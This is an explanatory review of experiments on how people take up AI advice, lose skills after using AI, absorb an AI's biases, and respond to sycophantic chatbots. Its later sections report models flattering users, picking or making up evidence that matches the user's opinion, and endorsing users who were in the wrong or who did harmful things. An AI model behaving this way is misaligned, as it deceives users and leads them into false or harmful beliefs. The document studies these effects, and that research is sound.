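Many experiments on advice have found almost the opposite problem. In the usual set-up, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far the person moved towards the adviser's estimate, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. If you first say 20, the adviser says 70 and you settle on 38, your score is 18/50 = 0.36.

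Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) found the same average with artificial advisers in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Their participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, judged which way most of the coherent ones were heading, and said how confident they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence and could revise their own. Each participant worked with seven advisers in turn, which differed in accuracy, confidence and how reliably their confidence indicated whether they were right. The two experiments had 89 participants in total, and the figures here come from the 46 in the first.

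The advisers were about as accurate as the participants on average, so participants should have moved about halfway toward the advice, but they moved 36% of the way. Advice still raised accuracy from 42% to 51%, and it didn't lower accuracy with any of the advisers. But when the advice was best, participants fell furthest short of the accuracy they could have reached. With an adviser 20 points more accurate than they were, they improved by 16 points but finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better by copying its answers. A statistical model that combined both judgements as well as possible would have been 12 points more accurate than the participants.

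Participants gave the best adviser's judgement less than half the weight, even though they correctly rated that adviser as more accurate than themselves. The same errors persisted in the second experiment, when Zonca and colleagues told people in advance how accurate they and each adviser were, so ignorance doesn't explain them. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), an account of the study, compares this to telling yourself a little too often that the expert knows more on average, but not in this particular case. People also moved further towards advisers who sounded more confident in general, even when those advisers were no more accurate.

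*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, found a similar pattern. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described as poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser was described as good. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that this caution may be reasonable outside the laboratory, where trusting the wrong person can have serious consequences. This resembles the defence of deference, since in both cases a habit that serves people well in ordinary life may look like an error in an experiment.

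The two sets of results differ partly because the tasks do. Zonca's participants had seen the dots and committed to an answer before they saw any advice. In the film studies, people could ask the AI before they had thought of an answer, and few would have remembered the detail. Zonca's participants could also compromise by moving their angle part of the way toward the advice, which isn't possible when the answers are a cat and a falcon. And chatbots explain their answers in fluent prose, while Zonca's advisers showed only a line and a confidence rating. No experiment here varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

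Findings that people rely on AI too much and too little also conflict less than they seem to, because the same experiment can show both. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people relied on the AI too much when it was wrong, but they also got 29% of questions wrong when it would have given them the right answer, often because they never asked. In the meta-analysis, people responded only weakly to the quality of the advice, and moved nearly a third of the way towards even a poor adviser's answer. Simply telling people to trust AI less would reduce the errors they make by following wrong answers but increase the errors they make by missing right ones.

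### Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to catch its errors?

People usually need some ability to work out the right answer in order to reject a wrong one. If using AI weakens that ability, deferring to AI could lead people to defer to it even more. None of the studies below tested whether people would catch planted errors, but several tested how well people did after losing access to the AI.

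Such tests are more informative than most of the earlier evidence. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, point out that much of it was correlational or came from small samples. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, for example, office workers and other professionals reported putting less effort into thinking when they used AI. That could mean their skills were fading or that they were sensibly saving effort. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with ChatGPT, but their sample was small, and less activity during a task doesn't show that someone has become worse at it.

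Liu and colleagues ran three online randomised experiments. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tackled three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The figures are percentages of the final three questions.

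| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| 2, fractions | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| 3, reading | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with failed attention checks, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment instead screened people at the start with a test they took without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, though it was significant in the reading experiment.

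How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked it for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed to begin with. The few who had access to the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%, the most of any group, which suggests that such differences were large.

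It is also unclear whether anyone lost a skill. The people without AI had just worked through about a dozen problems themselves, seeing the solution whenever they made a mistake, so they may have improved while the AI users missed the practice. The AI users may also have been annoyed at losing their help, and they weren't paid more for trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. Their experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months.

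Studies of real courses cover longer periods. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* reports that students with unrestricted access did better during practice but worse afterwards, when they no longer had the tutor. A version with safeguards designed to support learning avoided much of this harm. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting drop in performance.

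AI can also build skill. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is compatible with the others because the comparison group had no help and the ChatGPT help was meant to teach. Liu's participants, in contrast, could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

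For experienced professionals, the main worry is losing a skill they already have. Shaw and Nave cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which reported that doctors who used AI to help examine patients' bowels became worse at doing so without it. The study, conducted at several hospitals, was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. If the AI did cause it, the doctors best placed to notice the AI's mistakes would become less able to do so the longer they worked with it.

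## Do people take on an AI's biases and keep them?

If someone adopts an AI's wrong answer, the harm may end with that answer. It lasts longer if using a biased AI also shifts the person's unaided judgements towards the AI's bias, an effect called bias transmission. It can also spread if developers use those judgements to train new models. Many experiments show that people follow biased advice while they have it. Fewer show that people's unaided judgements change, and those experiments lasted a single session. None of them tested whether the changed judgements biased a new model.

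### Following biased advice

Companies that use AI to sort job applications often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI this way said they don't reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human reviewers correct a racially biased AI. The researchers asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five men to interview for a job. Two candidates were white, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. Each valid choice therefore included two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers measured how often participants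 chose both white men.

Participants chose once without AI, then three times with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was about as strong as the bias the researchers had measured in three real models. The severely biased AI recommended men from only one group.

For well-paid jobs, people without AI chose a white majority 49% of the time. When a moderately biased AI favoured white men 74% of the time, people using it favoured them 75% of the time, and when it favoured them 26% of the time, people did so 25% of the time. When the AI was severely biased in either direction, people followed it in about 90% of choices. Wilson told the University of Washington that people accept an AI's biases unless they are obvious, but judging by these figures, they mostly seem to accept obvious bias too.

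Participants gave up little by following the AI, because they had to leave out one of four equally good candidates and could use its recommendation as a tiebreaker. Each person also saw each level of bias only once, which made a moderate bias hard to spot. Distrusting the AI didn't fully protect people from its bias. Among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against white men still lowered the chance of a white majority for well-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points. The trial without AI always came first, so the study didn't test whether using the AI changed people's later unaided choices.

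Biased advice can also push people away from their existing prejudices. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people looked at strangers' faces and picked character traits that seemed to fit. Without advice, people tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female traits for women. Recommendations that matched the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, and recommendations that contradicted them reversed it. The same happened when GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions of the strangers based on the chosen traits.

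Allan and colleagues concluded that stereotypes spread more easily than challenges to them. In their second experiment, participants showed 46% of the bias in the advice when it reinforced stereotypes and 29% when it challenged them. But this measure includes the stereotyping that people began with. If they started at 8.5% in the stereotypical direction and both kinds of advice moved them by 37.5 percentage points, they would end at 46% in one direction and 29% in the other, even though both kinds were equally persuasive. How often people accepted the recommendations is better evidence. They accepted challenging ones less often than reinforcing ones for men's faces, but about equally often for women's. These experiments also didn't test people after the advice was removed.

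### Learning a bias from an AI

To find out whether people learn a bias from an AI, researchers have to look at judgements people make without seeing the AI's answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024) did this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time. This bias was strongest at the start and mostly faded with practice.

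The researchers then trained a small image classifier, not a language model, on these 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were again more sad, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of them.

Next, 50 new people did the task alone for 150 trials and had no overall bias by the end. For another 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer to the same faces, and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched 33% of the time. More importantly, their first answers also shifted, and they couldn't have been copying because they gave those answers before seeing the network's. They said "more sad" 50% of the time before the trials with the network and 56% on average during them. Over those trials, the rate rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last.

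### Why noisy labels amplify bias

People answered "more sad" 53% of the time and the network 65% of the time, so a bias of 3 points above 50% became one of 15. The network amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy as well as biased, with only 63% of them correct. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on labels with different amounts of noise.

| Training labels | Correct labels (%) | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
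|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 97 | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63 | 3 | 15 |
| Random, but leaning to "more sad" | 50 | 3 | 50 |

Training can turn a slight bias in the labels into a total bias in the network, because it rewards matching as many labels as possible. If 53% of the labels are "more sad" but they are assigned at random, the faces contain no clue to the label. The network then does best by answering "more sad" every time, which matches 53% of the labels. Guessing "more sad" only 53% of the time would match about 50% (0.53² + 0.47²).

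When nearly all the labels are correct, the network is much more accurate if it uses the faces. Switching 3% of all labels mislabels only 6% of the happy sets, so the other 94% are still labeled correctly in its training data.

People's answers fall in between. When a set is clearly happy, most people say so, and the network can learn this. When a set is almost balanced, people's answers split almost evenly, and a slight lean makes "more sad" the majority answer. A network that learns to give the majority answer will say "more sad" for nearly all such sets. A language model that always picks the most likely answer can exaggerate a bias in its training text in the same way.

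### Does it matter that the adviser is an AI?

Glickman and Sharot also ran a version with people in place of the network. A second group of 50 people studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces, answering "more sad" 55% of the time. A third group worked with the second group's answers in the same way that other participants had worked with the network's. The third group's own judgements did not shift reliably.

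The human advisers had much less bias to pass on than the network, so this result doesn't show that people resist each other's biases. The researchers swapped the labels for two more groups to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI.

| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Switched after disagreement (%) | Rise in "more sad" first answers (points) |
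|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33 | 6.4 |
| Network | Person | 17 | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 32 | 2.5 |
| People | Person | 11 | 0.9 |

People who thought their adviser was an AI switched their answers about a third of the time, whether or not it really was one. The label also affected their own first answers, but these shifted more when the advice came from the network, whose answers were more biased. How often someone gives in to an AI therefore only partly shows how much of its bias they pick up.

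### Learning from accurate and inaccurate AI

Another experiment shows that the same process can improve people's judgement. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots were moving from left to right. Participants gave an estimate, then decided how much weight to give the AI's answer before seeing it. They worked with three simple programs in turn. One was always right, one was 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors of about the same size.

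The biased program raised people's average error towards the right from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The program with random errors caused no reliable bias, which suggests that people pick up an adviser's consistent errors more readily than its scattered ones. With the accurate program, the average size of people's errors fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

These effects were small but grew with practice. In follow-ups with 50 people each, five blocks with the biased program produced an average bias of 5 points, while five blocks with the accurate program reduced errors by 3.6 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equal influence. If people don't notice they are learning a bias, they have little reason to correct it.

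The improvement probably overstates what people would learn from an ordinary AI. The accurate program gave the exact answer every time and participants had no other feedback, so it worked like an answer key, and the biased program worked like one with mistakes. Glickman and Sharot accept that learning from the biased program may be perfectly rational if people think the AI is better at the task than they are.

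The last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for photos of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Fifty people saw these images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. Before and after, they chose which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after. A control group who saw abstract patterns chose him 28% of the time before and 27% after.

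This test comes closer to everyday life, where people see AI-generated pictures without asking for advice. It also measured judgements after the images had gone, but only immediately after. The question has no agreed right answer, and some participants may have taken the images as a hint about what the researchers expected.

### After the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens when an AI stops giving advice. Their participants imagined that they were diagnosing a disease from tissue samples made of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative, and for the other half the reverse was true. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

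After working with the AI, participants continued without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the experiment with a comparison group that never had the AI, and made the AI wrong about samples with 60% dark cells instead. The figures are the percentage of wrong answers on the samples that the AI got wrong. In the 2026 row, the people without AI had read a warning that AI can make mistakes, but the people who used the AI had not.

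| Experiment | While using the AI | After the AI was gone | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, experiment 2 | 35 | 18 | 5 |
| 2023, experiment 3 | 37 | 33 | 7 |
| 2026, experiment 3 | 35 | 24 | 6 |

Unlike the people judging faces, these participants knew the rule and could check every recommendation by looking at the sample. Most noticed that the AI made mistakes. Practising alone first didn't protect them either. In the third experiment of 2023, people who began without AI got 7% of these samples wrong on their own and 37% wrong once they had the AI.

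At least some people seem to have learned a different dividing line. If they had only stopped paying attention and needed time to start again, they should also have made more mistakes on other samples. But in the second experiment of 2023, after losing the AI, they got only 2% of the mirror-image samples wrong, compared with 18% of those the AI had misjudged. They also carried the bias over to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule didn't cover. They classified 58% of these in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 43% among people who never had the AI.

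Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased advice can influence people "in the long term", but their experiments don't show this. Participants began the unaided trials straight after the assisted ones, and the whole session in the third experiment of 2026 took about 13 minutes. In two of the three experiments in the table, the error rate had fallen substantially by then. The 2026 result is a useful replication, but it comes from the same researchers using the same task and another simulated AI.

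There is little evidence from real work over longer periods. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions, but a case study can't easily rule out other causes. Glickman and Sharot say it is still unknown how long the effect lasts. To find out, researchers would need to retest people days or weeks after they used a biased AI.

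### Can experience correct the bias?

A learned bias may not fade when people see the results of their decisions, because the bias also affects which results they see. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) showed this with 105 practising doctors, who each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 imaginary patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned the outcome after each decision.

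The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at an average of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20).

Their own choices had made the labels look correct. At those treatment rates, about

0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 65%

of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, just because more of them got the drug. A doctor could have found the error by comparing treated and untreated patients within each group. But on average only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients went untreated, which is too few for a good comparison. The hiring models in Wu and colleagues' experiment got stuck in a similar way, because they never tried the applicants who would have proved them wrong.

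Outcomes in real medicine are often slower and harder to interpret, so they may correct the error even less. But real doctors can read trial results and talk to colleagues, sources of information that the experiment deliberately left out. Vinas and colleagues asked for the ratings straight after the last patient, so their study doesn't show whether the belief would have lasted.

### From people's judgements to the next model

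People often check labels suggested by an AI, which developers then use to train new systems. If a reviewer misses an error, it can pass into the new system even if nobody's own judgement has changed. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Reviewers accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the correction themselves. Those with favourable views of AI also missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. The researchers did not train a new model on the results.

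Glickman and Sharot's face experiment follows a bias through more of the loop, from people to a network and then to other people. The bias roughly doubled, from 3.1 points in the first group to 6.3 in the group that used the network. The researchers didn't train a second network on the new answers, so nobody knows whether the bias would have doubled again.

Even if it did, the result would depend on how many of the new labels came from people who had used the AI. Call that share *q*, and suppose everyone else keeps the original bias of 3.1 points. If each trip through the network doubles the bias *b* in the labels, then

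next b = q × 2b + (1 − q) × 3.1

The bias levels off at about 4.7 points when q is a quarter, but when q is a half it grows by about 1.6 points each round until something else stops it. The doubling could also change, because it depends partly on how noisy the labels are. More careful labelling would make the network exaggerate the bias less, and checking some labels against the true answers would reveal the bias.

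## What does an agreeable AI do to a person's beliefs?

A sycophantic chatbot pushes each user towards what that user already believes, unlike the network in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, which pushed everyone towards the same answer. So two people who disagree may both come away from the chatbot more confident. Two theoretical papers from 2026 argue that this could mislead even a perfectly logical person. Experiments with real people have had more mixed results.

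### Evidence made from your own guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines what happens when a user states a hypothesis and the chatbot responds with examples that fit it.

Suppose that 80% of reviews of a good café are favourable, compared with 20% of reviews of a bad one. A certain café is good, but a hundred people each think there is a 40% chance that it is. When they tell a chatbot their opinion, 40 say the café is good and 60 say it is bad. The chatbot then writes each person the kind of review they would expect given the opinion they stated, and they take it for a real one.

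On average, 44 people get a favourable review (80% of the 40 and 20% of the 60). By Bayes' rule, their belief that the café is good rises to 0.32/0.44, or 73%. The other 56 get an unfavourable review, and their belief falls to 0.08/0.56, or 14%. Everyone is now more confident, but the average belief is still 40%. With real reviews, 80 people would have seen a favourable one, and the average would have risen to 61%.

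The same thing happens with any number of hypotheses. Let p(h) be the user's belief in hypothesis h and p(d) the probability, in the user's eyes, of seeing example d. The chatbot's examples follow the user's beliefs, so across many users each example really does turn up with probability p(d). The average belief afterwards is therefore

Σ p(d) × [p(h) × p(d | h) / p(d)] = p(h) × Σ p(d | h) = p(h)

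where the sums run over all possible examples. The p(d) terms cancel, and the probabilities of all the examples under h add up to 1. If the conversations continue, about 40 of the hundred people end up certain that the café is good and 60 end up certain that it is bad.

This result assumes that people voice opinions in proportion to how strongly they hold them. If all hundred had instead named the option they thought more likely, they would all have said "bad", and their average belief in the truth would have fallen to 26%. If they had started at 60% instead of 40%, they would all have said "good", and the average would have risen to 74%. When people answer this way, an agreeable chatbot strengthens the majority's view, whether or not it is right.

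The more important assumption is that users take the examples at face value. Someone who knows that the chatbot is only illustrating her own opinion learns nothing from a review and should keep her belief at 40%. Partial doubt reduces the effect without removing it. For example, if she says that the café is bad and thinks there is an even chance that the review is real, an unfavourable review lowers her belief to 29% instead of 14%. The effect on real people therefore depends on how much they discount what an agreeable chatbot tells them.

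### Guessing a rule about numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a version of a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people think of something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got another example from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. They made three guesses in all.

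| Chatbot | Example after the guess "increases by 2" | Found the rule (%) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5 | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 2-8-14 | 14.1 | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8-10-12 | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| Default | Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9 | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident, although 94% of them had the wrong rule. People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the correct rule. Most of the rest of that group had good reason to lose confidence.

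The evidence that contradiction helps is weaker. The number of people who found the rule did not differ significantly between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots (p = 0.143). Disconfirming examples clearly lowered confidence, even among people who never found the rule, but they worked only half as well as random ones. An example like 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "increasing even numbers", while a random list can rule out both.

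More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the people who left were stuck, the random group's success rate is too high. But dropout can't explain the whole gap. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, about 24% of the group would still have succeeded.

Flattery is also a doubtful explanation for the default chatbot's poor result. A fifth version, told to praise participants enthusiastically, did no worse than the default, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. GPT-5.1 may instead have been following the pattern of the numbers, since the obvious way to continue from 2-4-6 is 8-10-12. Batista and Griffiths list this among several possible explanations.

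The experiment also differs from the theory in how the examples are chosen. In the theory, they come from the user's guess alone, but the confirming chatbot's examples had to fit the true rule as well. For instance, it never showed 3-5-7, although that would have confirmed "increases by 2". Participants therefore saw true evidence that was selected to fit their guesses.

### How a logical user could spiral

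Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations with a chatbot that can draw on some real evidence. The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. Vaccines are safe, but she starts out undecided, believing this with 50% probability. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more strongly she believes an opinion, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.

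On some turns, the chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. On the others, it flatters her by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. She assumes that every report is honest and random, so each one multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). Once the reports against vaccines outnumber those in favour by 12, she is more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

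Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral when a user becomes sure of a falsehood. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of flattery. Spirals were very rare with an honest chatbot, but significantly more common when it flattered on just 10% of turns. When it always flattered, half of the users became sure of the falsehood, because nothing they heard depended on the facts. A chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled people, but less often.

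Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. Each fact has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so at least one of the two does in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²). A chatbot that always flatters can therefore support a false opinion with a true fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact chosen at random. If the chatbot flatters on more than about 42% of its turns, a user already convinced of the falsehood will mostly hear true facts that seem to confirm it.

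Warning the user also helped. In this version, she knows that the chatbot may flatter her and estimates how often from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but when the chatbot flattered her on 10 to 50% of turns, they were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot. At higher rates, she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting its reports. When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, some extra risk remained, and the truthful chatbot misled these wary users more often than the one that made things up. The researchers suspect that selective truths leave fewer signs of flattery.

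Still, the risk to an informed user must be small. If she understands how the chatbot works and has realistic expectations about how often it flatters, then when she is 99% sure of something, she will be wrong at most 1% of the time. Since she starts at 50%, her chance of a spiral can't exceed 1 in 99, averaged over the rates of flattery she thinks possible. The paper's "ideal Bayesians" are in serious danger only when they wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. But Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very small rate of spirals would affect many people if a billion use chatbots.

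Some people may not become sceptical even when they notice the flattery. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some users grew wary of a chatbot that always agreed, while others accepted the agreement as valid or even welcomed it. On the other hand, the simulated user has no other sources. A real user might ask a friend, read a newspaper or get bored and stop, and any of these could interrupt a spiral.

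### How closely do chatbots follow the user?

The danger in these models depends on how often real chatbots adapt to the user's opinion. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70% of the time, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths note that chatbots in those tests abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The 50 to 70% figure therefore overstates how often agreeing with the user leads a chatbot into error.

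Simply stating an opinion may have little effect on a model's verdict. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each prompt began with the user's belief, and each belief appeared as often as its opposite, so a model that ignored the user would agree half the time. The models agreed 47 to 57% of the time.

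Asking for one side of the argument had a much larger effect. When the user also asked the model to focus on reasons for or against their view, the final answer went the requested way 59 to 84% of the time, depending on the model. This happened even with settled facts, and more reasoning made no consistent difference. Some of these answers may be reasonable, since a model could read the request as asking it to argue a case. But a user who asks only for supporting reasons and then treats the "yes" as an independent verdict makes the mistake Batista and Griffiths describe.

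Other studies have found that a stated opinion has a larger effect. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Wang and colleagues in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. In Xiao and Yu's search experiment, a wrong suggestion sharply lowered one model's accuracy. Adas and colleagues may have found a smaller effect because they used familiar facts and much-debated issues, on which models tend to give consistent answers. In theory, training for approval produces the most agreement when a model starts out undecided.

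People's own biases don't seem to pass directly to the model. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) put a user message before Malberg and colleagues' tests for nine biases. The message was either neutral or showed one of the nine biases. In six of the eight models, a biased message increased the average size of the model's bias by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

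A neutral message usually increased a model's bias more than a biased message did. For Llama-3.1-8B, bias rose by 0.086 after a neutral message and 0.051 after a biased one. A message that showed a particular bias was also no more likely to produce that bias than any other. Weerasekara and colleagues think that obvious signs of bias may prompt a model to suppress it. The models tested are now old, but the results suggest that tests using a single prompt, as most do, can mismeasure how biased a model is in conversation.

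### Advice that brings people closer together

A chatbot can also choose arguments that favour the user's side. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured how much this changes people's decisions. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

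The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. If people had taken these considerations at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that they would move apart.

Talking to the chatbot brought the two groups' decisions closer together. Without AI, their average decisions differed by 1.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's decisions typically vary). The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Scoring the three yes-or-no decisions differently gives a smaller reduction of 0.13. Decisions moved clearly or marginally closer in 10 of the 30 tasks, and further apart in only one.

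The chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Random noise would not do that, though it could also narrow the gap, because people who start near one end of a scale have more room to move towards the other. Decisions also moved closer together when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments or stated more facts. The simplest explanation is that even slanted advice contains useful information.

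Conlon and Schwardmann think that people also expect flattery and correct for it, but their evidence is indirect. They gave some participants a more sycophantic version of the chatbot, in which 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the gap was about the same as without AI. We would expect this if people correct for the amount of flattery they are used to and the new chatbot exceeds it. People who used AI at least weekly also moved closer together than people who used it less, perhaps because they had learned how much to discount. But frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

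The researchers also checked whether newer chatbots were worse. They sent the opening messages from the experiment to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them favoured the user's side, but 73.5% did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and this tendency has shown no upward trend since 2024. The test covered only first replies, so it doesn't show what happens over a long conversation.

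These results are the best evidence that agreeable AI often doesn't harm ordinary decisions and may improve them. They are less informative about beliefs that people care deeply about. One task, for example, was to decide how many hours to spend training an imaginary horse, and few people have much of their identity invested in that choice.

### Hearing that you were right

Personal conflicts are a harder test, because people often want to hear that they behaved well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The models also endorsed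 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the poster in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot. Participants in all three experiments then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

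People who read an approving reply rated themselves 1.5 to 2.0 points more in the right in the imagined disputes and 1.0 point more in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.0 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 0.5 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

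But everyone in these experiments received advice, so it isn't clear whether approval made people more stubborn or disapproval made them more apologetic. If the effect came mostly from disapproval, the experiments are mainly evidence that contradiction by an AI can help people see their mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The researchers also couldn't know who had been in the wrong in the real conflicts. In addition, people's intentions may differ from what they later do.

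The results cast doubt on the idea that people discount flattery. Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and approval had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as objective. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, some participants believed the reply came from a person and others believed it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but its approval affected them just as much. Approving replies also tended to leave out the other person's point of view, so participants had less information to correct the reply with.

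Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated the approving chatbot's answers 9 to 15% better than the disapproving one's and were 13% more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked extra flattery slightly less, but they compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. The two findings are therefore compatible, and people may enjoy agreement only up to a point.

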